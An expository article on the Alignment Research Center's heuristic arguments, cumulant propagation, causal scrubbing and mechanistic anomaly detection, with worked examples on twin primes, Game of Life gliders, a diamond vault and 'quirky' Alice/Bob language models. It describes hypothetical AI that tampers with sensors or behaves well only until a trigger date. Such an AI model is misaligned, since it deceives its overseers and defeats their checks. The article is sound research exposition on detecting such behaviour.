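Some true claims may have no proof. Suppose a complicated function *f* gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent pattern or bias. The claim that, for every *N* above 100, more than 1% of its first *N* values are 1 is almost certainly true, but a proof would need some special structure in *f*, and *f* may have none. Christiano, Neyman and Xu suspect that most truths are like this. They think mathematicians succeed at proofs partly because they avoid subjects that lack such structure. People who want to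 understand a trained network cannot choose their subject this way.

Checking every input is always one way to prove a fact about a finite circuit. With *n* binary inputs this takes 2ⁿ steps, and each step seems to come out right by coincidence, so the proof is as surprising as the fact it was meant to explain. This suggests that good proofs are enlightening for some reason other than their certainty, and that an argument might be enlightening without being certain.

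### The presumption of independence

A heuristic argument derives an estimate from the structure of a problem and uses a default guess wherever the structure is too hard to follow. This default, the presumption of independence, estimates the probability of events A and B both happening as P(A) × P(B) until a connection between them is found. Similarly, it estimates the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y. Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives a short example that treats the digits of π as random and estimates that a tenth of them are 0. Confidence in such an estimate comes from a thorough search for further structure, whereas a proof has to allow for any structure there could be.

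Christiano, Neyman and Xu use twin primes as an example. These are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Among the numbers up to *N*, about one in ln *N* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs, or about 5,200 below a million.

The next step is to revise this estimate. If *x* is a prime above 2, it is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but if *x* is not a multiple of 3, the chance for *x* + 2 is only 1/2, which multiplies the estimate by (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. The factor for 5 is 0.9375, and the factors for larger primes approach 1. Together these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 6,900. Because primes are more common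 among smaller numbers, using 1/ln *x* for each number instead of 1/ln *N* for all of them raises the estimate again, to about 8,250, compared with a true count of 8,169.

Revisions can also overturn a conclusion. The same starting argument gives the same number of pairs *x* and *x* + 1 that are both prime, until one notices that one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe a subtler case, the equation *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³ in positive whole numbers. A heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, though very sparse ones, with about three among numbers up to a million, but there are none. With an estimate of three, finding no solutions up to a million would happen by chance about 5% of the time. A harder analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all, and the probability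 that a solution exists falls from 1 to 0. The original probability of 1, like any probability from a heuristic argument, did not account for the possibility of an overlooked connection, only for chance.

To make such reasoning precise, Christiano, Neyman and Xu define a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and any number of arguments about it and returns a best guess. Unlike a proof checker, which gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof, an estimator always returns a number. They want its estimates to behave like averages, so that the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the estimates for X and Y. It should not return a negative estimate when given a proof that the quantity cannot be negative. Irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change the estimate, and the estimate for XY should be the product of the estimates for X and Y unless there is a reason to connect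 them. In 2022 they knew of no estimator that met all their conditions.

They deliberately do not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each either +1 or −1, so that the best guess for their sum is 0. A proof that one of them is +1 raises the guess to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who wanted to mislead an estimator could usually do so by choosing which valid arguments to give it, which matters if the arguments come from an untrusted source.

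### Why sampling does not explain

Running a model on many random inputs and counting how often it does something is much easier than estimating the frequency with a heuristic argument. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of a thousand random inputs, that is stronger evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument could give, because the count does not depend on having noticed every relevant connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu still find this method unsatisfying, because the thousand runs would give the same result if someone scrambled the circuit until nobody could understand it. The count shows that some feature of the circuit makes it output 1, but not which feature. They call this inductive reasoning, because it infers a cause from its effects, and contrast it with deductive reasoning, which starts from the circuit's structure and works forward to the output.

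Sampling also fails for very rare events. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples, but a heuristic argument can do it quickly for many circuits. For ELK, the more important difference is that a heuristic argument has intermediate steps, which a sampled frequency such as 90.1% lacks. When the model later makes the same prediction about a new scene, people can check whether those steps hold there too.

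### Following averages through a small layer

Christiano, Neyman and Xu also describe an algorithm called cumulant propagation, which passes summary statistics through a computation instead of individual inputs. In one of their examples, the inputs *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the output is (*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 + *z*₂).

The simplest version tracks only means. The mean of *z*₁ + *z*₂ is 0 and the mean of 1 + *z*₂ is 1, so the mean of the output would be 0 × 1 = 0 if the two factors were independent. But *z*₂ appears in both factors, so their covariance is 1, the variance of *z*₂. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so the correct mean is 0 × 1 + 1 = 1.

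Tracking every covariance in a large model would be slow, so in another version an argument is a list of the pairs to track. The program computes the covariances of those pairs and sets all others to zero, treating the unlisted pairs as independent. In the example, the estimate is 0 with an empty list and 1 with a list that traces *z*₂ into both factors.

Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups of quantities. The first-order cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the second-order cumulant of a pair is their covariance. The third-order cumulant of X, Y and Z is the part of their joint average that means and covariances leave unexplained:

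κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X],

where E stands for the average. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third and higher order are zero. Cumulant propagation treats any cumulant that it does not track as zero.

A layer of a neural network forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes each sum through a simple function. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For example, a layer with two units might compute the sums *u* = *z*₁ and *v* = 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂, and ReLU(*u*) and ReLU(*v*) could represent the brightness that a predictor expects on two cameras. Both sums have mean 0 and variance 1 (for *v*, 0.36 + 0.64). Their covariance is 0.6, which comes entirely from *z*₁.

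The next step is ReLU. Each output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. For the covariance of the outputs one can use a series that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. For ReLU and two sums like these with covariance *c*, it begins

*c*/4 + *c*²/(4π) + …

With *c* = 0.6, the first two terms are 0.150 and 0.029, which add up to 0.179. The exact covariance is 0.180. The average product of the two brightnesses is therefore 0.399² + 0.180 = 0.339, more than twice the 0.159 that independence would give. Sampling would give about the same number, but the calculation also shows that the excess comes from the weight of 0.6 that carries *z*₁ into the second unit. If that weight were zero, the two cameras would vary independently.

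In a deeper network, the program repeats these steps layer by layer. After a ReLU, the values no longer follow a normal distribution, so the higher-order cumulants are no longer zero, and the estimates become less accurate unless the program tracks some of these cumulants.

Cumulant propagation can also give impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z are both 0.9. If the program does not track the covariance of X and Z, it treats it as zero and estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. A more sensible guess for the missing covariance would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which would give +0.42. Tracking every pair avoids the problem for covariances, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no way to avoid it for higher-order cumulants without taking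 exponentially longer. They did not consider cumulant propagation the right definition of a heuristic argument because of this failure to respect proofs, though it met all their other conditions for an estimator.

### What cumulant propagation can do now

Wu and colleagues made the method much more accurate for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next. They estimated the average output of networks with random weights. In a wide network, two different units usually have a small covariance, so the later terms of the series hardly matter. But a single unit's variance does not shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting its series short causes an error that remains even in wide networks. One of their changes was therefore to compute single-unit variances more exactly.

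The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width of the network. The proof covers polynomial functions in place of ReLU, but experiments with ReLU networks were consistent with it. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling needed for the same accuracy. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the method sometimes estimated an event's probability to within 30% when the event was a hundred times too rare to detect by sampling with similar resources. It often still took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize the program for the hardware.

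These networks were untrained. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, so the program would need advice about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. It expects the inductive step, updating the advice as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

The work also reflects a change in how the Alignment Research Center (ARC) judges explanations. According to its *Competing with sampling*, ARC reorganised its research in 2025 around the more concrete goal of beating random sampling at understanding what networks output. ARC's *AlgZoo* equates an explanation of a trained model with a mechanistic estimate of its loss. The larger aim is still to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to detect misalignment, according to *Returning to ARC*, an announcement by the organisation's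 returning executive director. Accuracy on average is a good research target because it is easy to measure and hard to fake. For ELK, an explanation must also be able to apply, or fail to apply, to one particular prediction.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, developed an alternative to heuristic arguments called causal scrubbing. In causal scrubbing, an explanation is a hypothesis about which differences between inputs matter to which parts of the model. To test it, researchers replace each part's activations with activations from other inputs that should make no difference to that part if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis passes the test if the model still behaves as before.

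In the vault with two sensors, one hypothesis is that the sensor predictions depend only on "D or T", where D means that the diamond is present and T that someone has tampered with both sensors. Researchers could swap internal states between any two scenes that agree on "D or T" without changing any prediction. The hypothesis that only D matters allows swaps between any two scenes that agree on D. A tampered scene might then receive its state from a scene with an empty pedestal and working sensors, or vice versa, and the prediction would flip. With the probabilities used earlier, this would happen in only about 0.2% of scenes.

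Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by altering the model and running it, while a heuristic argument must derive the behaviour from the weights. Scrubbing is therefore easier to apply to existing networks, but it depends on sampling, so it will seldom detect a mechanism as rare as tampering. The Alignment Research Center regards causal scrubbing as a plausible substitute for heuristic arguments in its plan and expects the two to face similar difficulties.

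### Finding gliders

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (December 2022) gives the clearest example of using an explanation to recognise something in a model. It is set in the Game of Life, the grid of live and dead cells in which Christiano and colleagues compared the translator with the simulator. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four timesteps one square further right and one square further down.

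Some scientists observe the grid through two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. At each timestep, a sensor reports whether its cell is alive. The scientists don't know the game's rules or about any five-cell pattern. They notice that each sensor fires on 0.1% of timesteps and that B often fires exactly 100 timesteps after A, which they call an A-B pattern. If the sensors were independent, A-B patterns would occur on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of timesteps, but they occur on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that some object travels from A to B, and they name it a glider.

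The scientists then train a model to generate realistic sensor readings from random numbers, and it reproduces the surplus of A-B patterns. Suppose the model works by filling a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, running the rules for 1,000 timesteps and reading off the two sensor cells. The scientists want to know why this computation produces so many A-B patterns.

The simplest heuristic argument treats all cells as independent at every timestep. A cell will be alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. If each cell starts alive with probability 10%, a cell has exactly three live neighbours out of eight with probability 3.3% and exactly two with probability 14.9%, so it is alive at timestep 1 with probability 3.3% + 10% × 14.9%, or about 5%. This figure is correct because the starting cells are independent. Repeating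 the calculation gives about 0.75% at timestep 2, which is much too low because live cells now tend to occur near one another. The estimated density then falls towards zero, while in the real game some stable debris, known as ash, remains.

These errors matter less than what the argument leaves out. It treats the two sensors as independent, so it gives the A-B pattern no more than the product of the two separate rates, and the surplus remains unexplained. A better argument follows a particular chain of events:

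1. At any given place, the starting grid contains the five cells of a glider with a probability of about 0.004%.
2. Live cells soon become rare, according to the simple argument, so the glider will probably meet nothing on its way.
3. If the glider starts on the right diagonal, the rules of the game take it through A and then, after 25 moves of four timesteps each, through B.

This gives A-B patterns on about 0.004% of timesteps, which is 40 times the estimate that assumes independence but less than half the observed rate. Ignoring gliders that form after the start makes the estimate too low, while underestimating the ash in their path makes it too high. A more careful argument could correct both errors, each time by replacing a presumption of independence with a connection that someone had noticed. Even the rough argument shows where most of the surplus comes from.

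The same steps also provide a test. Let X be the event that a glider's five cells appear in the right place, and let Y be the event that nothing gets in its way. When the model generates a new A-B pattern, the scientists look in its grid and check whether X and Y happened. If both did, a glider caused the pattern. Otherwise the pattern was a coincidence or had some other cause. Suppose that one glider crosses A and another crosses B 100 timesteps later, both travelling in other directions. The readings match those from a single glider, but no glider started on the diagonal between the sensors, so X fails. If a glider passes A and crashes, and the debris sends a new glider towards B, then Y fails. A human simulator would report a glider in all these cases, because it would reason only from the readings.

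To build this detector, the scientists specified a regularity in the readings. The explanation of that regularity introduced the five-cell glider pattern, so nobody had to program it in. In an example this small, the scientists could also have learned what a glider is by reading the argument. They could not expect to understand the argument for a model with trillions of parameters, so the Alignment Research Center wants a procedure that checks the steps without anyone having to understand them.

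The test does not depend on how hard the knowledge is to elicit. For a travelling object of a billion cells, the explanation would need to include a billion-cell pattern, as would a direct translator. The pattern would belong in the explanation, whatever its length, because it accounts for the surplus of A-B patterns.

This example is easier than real cases in several ways. The model contains an explicit grid, so X and Y are simple to look up. People who already knew about gliders supplied the argument, but in practice someone would have to search for it. The example also involves only one cause. With several causes, people must decide how much of the regularity an explanation may leave out. The detector would also reject a real glider that came from a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, because X requires the glider to be there at the start.

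The idea also applies to models that do not simulate a physical world. In a 2023 interview with Filan, the Alignment Research Center's Mark Xu discussed an AI that checks the date every day and behaves well only before day 50. Training lasts until day 40, so the AI always behaves well during training. Any explanation of this good behaviour must include the step that the date check always comes out true. On day 50 that step fails, and people can see that the usual explanation no longer applies, even if they cannot tell what the AI is about to do. Xu said that by "mechanism" he means something close to a heuristic argument of this kind.

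In both examples, each step is an event that either happens or does not. In cumulant propagation, a step may be an average, such as the covariance of 0.6 between *u* and *v*, and a single input has no covariance. One natural substitute is the product *uv*, whose average over all inputs is the covariance. The product is the sum of 0.6*z*₁², which comes from the shared input, and 0.8*z*₁*z*₂, which averages to zero. When *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 2, the product is 2.2. The shared input contributes only 0.6 of this, and the other 1.6 arises because *z*₂ is also large. So the shared input explains all of the covariance but only about a quarter of the product in this case. The Alignment Research Center thought that cumulant propagation would allow this kind of breakdown, but it did not know whether heuristic arguments in general would.

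## Testing whether a prediction was made for the usual reason

The scientists decided whether a glider caused a new A-B pattern by checking whether the steps of their explanation had happened in the model's grid. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), the general form of this check, flags inputs on which a model produces a familiar output by an unfamiliar mechanism.

The Alignment Research Center states the problem in terms of a function *f* that runs the model on an input and assigns a number to some property of its output. For example, *f* might be 1 when the predicted video shows a safe diamond and 0 when it does not. On a trusted dataset, *f* varies around its mean, E[*f*], and certain mechanisms in the model account for the variation. The task is to determine, for a new input *x*∗, how much of the difference *f*(*x*∗) − E[*f*] comes from those mechanisms.

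The vault with two sensors gives a small example. Let D be 1 when the diamond is present and T be 1 when someone has tampered with both sensors, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.001 as before. Let *f* be 1 when the predictor expects both sensors to show a safe diamond. Then *f* equals D + T, its mean is 0.901, and

*f*(*x*∗) − E[*f*] = (D − 0.9) + (T − 0.001).

| Scene | Contribution of the diamond | Contribution of tampering | Total |
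|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, sensors working | +0.100 | −0.001 | +0.099 |
| Diamond gone, sensors faked | −0.900 | +0.999 | +0.099 |

The predicted readings and the total are identical. But in the faked scene, the missing diamond alone would lower *f* by 0.9, and only the tampering brings it back up.

This is easy to calculate because we know how the predictor works. For a trained network, we would first have to identify its mechanisms and say which are unusual. According to *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, there is no generally accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, and finding one is arguably the biggest part of the problem.

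Researchers who experiment on real models use substitutes. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors on a model's internal features to flag test cases that differ substantially from the training cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead made many small random changes to a model's weights and measured whether its loss on a new input rose and fell together with its loss on a set of trusted inputs. If the model uses the same mechanism for two inputs, the same changes should affect its loss on both.

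### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

In the interview with Filan, Xu compared MAD to how a factory finds faulty widgets. The staff may not know what a bad widget looks like, but they know the average one is good. They can measure every widget and reject any that is several standard deviations from the average on two or more measurements. With a capable AI, all such measurements may fail to reveal a fault, because the AI could have interfered with every sensor. MAD therefore looks for anomalies in how the AI arrives at its output.

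A model can process an unusual input with its usual mechanism. Xu's example is a model that has learned to add and then receives larger numbers than any in its training data. If it adds them with the same algorithm, he would not want a detector to flag them.

The reverse can also happen, as in a test case that the Alignment Research Center suggests. A program turns a string of 10,000 bits into a picture by drawing lines, circles and squares, and a detector learns to fire when there is a square near the middle. Usually it fires because the program drew a square there, but occasionally four separate lines happen to form one. The picture may look ordinary, so distinguishing the two cases requires looking at how the program and the detector produced the result.

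In the vault example, a detector of unusual inputs would miss good tampering if it checked the video, because the video would look like all the others. If it checked the planned actions instead, it would flag every plan that people would not have thought of themselves, and a powerful planner is useful in large part because it finds such plans.

### The argument in four premises

The case for MAD as a solution to ELK rests on four premises:

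1. The regularity in the predictor's output, a diamond that stays in view of every camera, has a mechanistic explanation that people or their tools can find.
2. On the trusted data, this explanation runs through the real diamond. The cameras show a diamond because it is there.
3. When someone tampers with the sensors, the predictor arrives at the same images by another mechanism.
4. For a new input, it is possible to check which mechanism produced the prediction.

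If all four are true, people can accept a plan when the predicted video looks good and the usual mechanism produced it, and reject the plan otherwise. They don't need labels for scenes they can't judge, or a reporter trained on human answers. But they learn less than they could from a direct translator, because the check can establish that the diamond is there or that something unusual is going on, but not what the unusual thing is.

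Premise 1 depends on whether anyone can find explanations for large models. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls failure to find them the natural candidate for the main technical risk. An explanation must be specific enough to distinguish a real diamond from a faked picture, though it need not be short or understandable to people. "The last layers draw a diamond whenever the earlier layers specify one" would be useless because it would be true in both cases.

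Accepting too many facts without explanation would also be useless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) once expected to accept some facts about a model without explanation, such as a queen being worth nine pawns to a chess program. But "the model tells the truth" might then have been accepted in the same way. In a 2026 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an essay by a former ARC researcher, Christiano wrote that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and that only facts about data from the outside world may remain unexplained.

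Premise 2 depends on the trusted data. If the data contain tampering that nobody noticed, the explanation will include it as one of the usual mechanisms. The explanation may also be too narrow. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted scene, the absence of thieves may be part of the usual reason that the diamond appears safe. A successful defence against a thief will then look anomalous, and it will be hard to tell this unfamiliar but honest outcome from tampering.

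The Alignment Research Center argues that premise 3 holds even if a robber replaces the diamond with an atom-for-atom copy, because the usual explanation for the diamond appearing on camera still fails. Normally the atoms stay in place because they are in a stable, low-energy arrangement that small disturbances cannot break up. The robbery is an enormous disturbance, and the arrangement is the same afterwards only because someone engineered it. If an action really did keep the diamond on camera for the usual reason, the Alignment Research Center thinks people could plausibly define that action as not stealing the diamond.

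The Alignment Research Center's essay on gliders treats strawberries the same way. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally occur together because strawberries grow from plants with a shared evolutionary history. In an atomic replica they occur together because a machine copied them, so the replica does not count as a strawberry. The essay defends this standard, which might seem too strict, with the example of a person who asks an AI to move them from one place to another. The AI should not kill the person and put a perfect copy at the destination.

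These differences are in the world, though, and MAD needs a difference inside the predictor. A crude predictor might have learned only that pictures tend to stay the same from one frame to the next. It would use the same mechanism to predict an unchanged picture after an ordinary hour and after a perfect theft. On the causal-role definition, this predictor does not know about the theft, so there is nothing for ELK to elicit. But a planner that relied on it could still choose a plan that leads to the theft.

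Premise 4 could fail even if the mechanisms differ inside the predictor, because there may be no efficient way to tell them apart. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished, in a sense strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had made little progress on turning this argument into a method. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists MAD as an optional part of its plan that is mostly on hold, and says that nobody has yet stated the hope as a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano gives a reason for the delay in *Returning to ARC*. He still expects explanations to help define goals in terms of the causes of regularities, but he thinks the bottleneck will probably be finding explanations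 at all.

### The epsilon rule

The explanation of a trained model's behaviour will rarely be a single story. A thousand different heuristics might each help to keep a predicted picture still, and nobody will have labelled them as honest or dishonest. The Alignment Research Center proposes a rule that works without such labels:

1. Find an explanation for why the diamond often appears safe on the trusted data.
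2. Choose a number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the share of these safe appearances that could be due to tampering or other bad causes.
3. Consider every sub-explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour. A sub-explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in the explanation and drops others.
4. For a new input on which the diamond appears safe, calculate how much of this appearance each of these sub-explanations accounts for. The smallest of these amounts is the input's score.

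The honest mechanisms together account for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, so they form one of the sub-explanations in step 3, and nobody needs to know which one. If tampering caused a new prediction, the honest mechanisms explain none of it, so the score is 0. The score is also 0 if the prediction came from a mechanism outside the explanation.

Suppose the diamond can appear safe for four separate reasons, and each safe appearance is due to exactly one of them. The labels in the table are for the reader, but people applying the rule would see only four unnamed mechanisms and their shares.

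| Reason | Share of safe appearances | Score when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the room | 0.60 | 1 |
| Visitors walk past the diamond | 0.395 | 1 |
| A cleaner lifts the diamond and puts it back | 0.004 | 0 |
| Someone tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0 |

With ε at 0.01, a sub-explanation can drop reasons whose shares add up to no more than 0.01. It can therefore drop the cleaner (and still cover 0.996 of the behaviour), the tampering (0.999), both (0.995) or neither (1). Every one of these sub-explanations includes the empty room and the visitors, so cases due to either of them pass. The sub-explanation that drops both the cleaner and the tampering doesn't explain cases due to either, so the rule flags those cases.

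The rule flags 0.5% of safe appearances on the trusted data, and four-fifths of these are due to an honest cleaner. These false alarms occur because the rule cannot distinguish the bad mechanism from other rare ones. *N* reasons give 2ᴺ sub-explanations, but there is no need to list them all when each case has a single cause, as here. The rule then flags a case exactly when its cause's share is at most ε, because dropping that one reason is enough to trigger the flag.

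An ε of 0.002 would be ideal, because the rule would flag only the tampering and let the cleaner through. At 0.0005, which is below the true share of tampering, no reason would be small enough to drop, so the rule would miss the tampering. At 0.4, the rule would treat visitors as suspicious too and flag 40% of safe appearances. Someone who is unsure of the true share should choose a value that is too high, since false alarms are at least visible.

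Xu told Filan that a large trusted dataset can put an upper bound on how often bad causes occur. If an AI does nothing bad in a million samples, it is unlikely to do bad things at a rate much above one in a million. A mechanism with probability *p* is missing from *n* independent samples with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% for a million samples and a probability of three in a million. So a million scenes without tampering would be good evidence that tampering occurs in fewer than three scenes per million, provided that people had checked every scene.

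Tampering needs to be this rare only in the trusted data, not among the plans the rule is later applied to. A planner that searches for good-looking videos may propose tampering far more often, but each such plan still gets a score of 0 because ε refers only to the trusted data.

### Choosing the regularity and measuring shares

Which causes the rule flags can also depend on how people describe the regularity. In the Alignment Research Center's glider example, a fuller argument might include three causes of an A-B pattern. Gliders produce the pattern on 0.004% of timesteps and coincidences on 0.0001%. Acorns, which are small patterns that expand until they reach both sensors, produce it on 0.000001%.

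If the scientists require a sub-explanation to account for 99.9% of all A-B patterns, it must include coincidences, which cause about 2.4% of them, so the detector would accept coincidences as gliders. But coincidences contribute nothing to the correlation between the sensors, and acorns account for only about 0.025% of it in this example. If the scientists instead require a sub-explanation to account for 99.9% of the correlation, it can leave out both coincidences and acorns, so the detector flags both.

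In these examples, every case has one cause and the shares add up neatly, but more often several mechanisms will contribute to a single prediction. If 70% of a prediction's effect comes from the empty room and 30% from the cleaner, the sub-explanation without the cleaner accounts for 70%, and the score is 0.7. People must then decide how high the score has to be for them to trust a plan.

Shares can also overlap or be negative. In the two-sensor vault, the diamond alone would give about 101% of the covariance between the sensors, and the negative term in the earlier calculation offsets the excess.

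The overlap is much worse for a single scene. Both sensors are 0.099 above their mean whenever the diamond appears safe, so the product of their deviations is 0.0098. In the faked scene, the diamond's own contribution to this product is (−0.9)², or 0.81. By this measure, the diamond accounts for more than 80 times the agreement between the sensors, even though there is no diamond, and the scene would pass. The contribution is so large because a missing diamond would also make the sensors agree, but both would show an empty pedestal. A usable score has to take account of what the sensors show, as well as whether they agree. The Alignment Research Center was nevertheless quite optimistic in 2022 that it could extend the epsilon rule to general heuristic explanations.

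### Behaviour with very many small causes

The epsilon rule treats a mechanism as suspicious when it accounts for a small share of safe appearances, so it works badly if every mechanism's share is small. Suppose a thousand heuristics each account for 0.1% of safe appearances and ε is 0.01. A sub-explanation may then drop any ten of them. Some acceptable sub-explanation will therefore leave out whichever heuristic produced a new prediction, so the rule flags every case.

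The Alignment Research Center gives a more extreme version, in which ε is one in a billion and the predictor has a billion equally important types of object permanence. When the diamond appears safe because of type 79,927,168, the rule cannot distinguish this type from sensor tampering, since each accounts for a tiny share of the behaviour.

One remedy is to make ε smaller than the share of any honest mechanism. With a thousand heuristics, an ε of 0.0005 would be enough if tampering accounted for an even smaller share. With a billion, people would need to know that tampering accounts for less than a billionth of the cases that appear safe, which would be very hard to establish with any dataset.

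The other remedy is to have the AI propose a range of plans that use the honest mechanisms in roughly their normal proportions, and have people judge the plans as a group. A sub-explanation that covers 99% of the trusted behaviour would also cover about 99% of such a group, even though it missed some plans. If most of the plans relied on tampering, the sub-explanation made up of the honest mechanisms would miss most of the group. Judging plans as a group would not help someone who needed to approve one particular plan.

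The Alignment Research Center considers false alarms of this kind mild and manageable, and regards false alarms about honest but unfamiliar plans as much more serious. In another comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one of its researchers named false positives in mechanistic anomaly detection among the biggest objections.

### Arguments split on an irrelevant detail

So far the list of mechanisms has been given in advance. If people or a search program can divide an explanation however they like, they can split one large mechanism into many small ones. For example, dividing "nobody enters the room" by the second of the day at which the scene begins would produce 86,400 reasons, each with about 0.0007% of the safe appearances. All of them would be far below an ε of 0.01, so the rule would flag even ordinary scenes.

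The Alignment Research Center describes the problem using gliders. Let X be any event in the starting grid, such as one distant cell being alive and another dead. The argument "sometimes a glider appears and travels from A to B" can be split into two:

- Sometimes X happens, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.
- Sometimes X does not happen, and a glider appears and travels from A to B.

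For any new A-B pattern, someone can choose an X that is true in this case but was rare in training. An argument that covers only cases without X then explains nearly all the training behaviour but not the new case, so the new case looks anomalous.

Such an X always exists. For example, X could be the event that 100 starting cells well away from the glider's path match the new grid exactly. Each cell starts out dead with probability 0.9, so the most likely arrangement is all 100 dead, which has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. The argument that excludes X therefore covers at least 99.997% of the gliders, which is above a threshold of 99.9%. The detector would reject every real glider because of cells that had nothing to do with it.

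Ordinary logic allows this. One can prove that Y is common by proving that X is common and that X implies Y, even if the proof that X implies Y never uses X. The epsilon rule therefore depends on which sub-explanations it allows. The Alignment Research Center wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum rather than training a classifier that can label any case as good or bad, because such a classifier could always make an exception for the case at hand.

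One way to exclude pointless conditions is to look for the simplest argument that explains most of the training behaviour. Mentioning 100 irrelevant cells makes an argument longer, so the simplest one would leave them out. This was the Alignment Research Center's first idea. It would also replace the search for the least favourable sub-explanation, because people would check the new case against a single argument and hope that it left out rare causes such as acorns or tampering. The Center thinks this works better than earlier ways of penalising reporters but doesn't think it always works. For instance, it could fail if the shortest argument covered a rare cause along with the common one, because excluding the rare cause would take extra words.

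The Alignment Research Center instead hopes that the structure of arguments will rule out arbitrary splits, in one of two ways. The first depends on what it means for an argument to cover a case. Suppose an argument claims that X is common and that X leads to Y, but the step from X to Y never uses X. That step still works when X is false. If this is enough for the argument to cover the case, adding an unused condition no longer excludes any cases. In the glider example, the five cells are there, the path is clear and the rules carry the glider from A to B, regardless of the state of the 100 distant cells.

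The second way is to find one explanation of the training behaviour first and allow only sub-explanations that are parts of it. The explanation of A-B patterns uses the glider's five cells, the empty path and the rules of the game. It does not include the 100 distant cells, so "these cells are not arranged like this, and a glider travels from A to B" is not a part of it. A sub-explanation can leave out the acorns, which are already a separate part of a fuller explanation, but it cannot add a new condition to the gliders.

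Both ideas need a formal account of arguments that defines when a step uses an assumption and what the parts of an argument are. The Alignment Research Center called both plausible in 2022 but had not shown that either works. The second also depends more on the original explanation. If a search program found an explanation that already treated each second of the day separately, its parts would include all the unwanted splits. The search would need a way to avoid needless distinctions, most obviously a preference for simpler explanations.

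A model may contain distinctions that look unnecessary. For example, a network could learn one heuristic for predicting that objects stay still in daylight and another for lamplight, even though a single heuristic would have worked for both. An accurate explanation would then have to treat them separately. If lamplit scenes made up less than ε of the trusted data, the rule would flag an untouched diamond under a lamp.

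## Experiments with anomaly detectors on trained models

The epsilon rule requires an explanation of the model, and nobody can yet produce one for a large trained network. Researchers have therefore tested mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) with cruder detectors. These record what a model's internal features look like on trusted inputs, then flag new inputs whose features look different.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

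Johnston and colleagues tested a wide range of anomaly detectors on "quirky" language models, using questions from datasets that Mallen and colleagues had built at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. These models learn to answer correctly if the prompt names Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it names Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 becomes 36. The detector gets only examples of the model answering as Alice, and has to flag the cases where the model answers as Bob.

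In the original datasets, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name "Alice", so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set contained 4 of the Alice-like names and the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained 12 other names of each kind and the hardest quarter of the questions. The honest test cases were therefore also new to the detector, and a detector that flagged everything new would have failed.

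The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on arithmetic and on questions about cities, science, the sentiment of a text and whether one sentence follows from another. The simplest features they gave the detectors were the models' activations. They also used attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if part of its activations were replaced, for instance with their average. Other detectors used features from a sparse autoencoder, or the effect of such replacements on a probe that predicts the model's answers.

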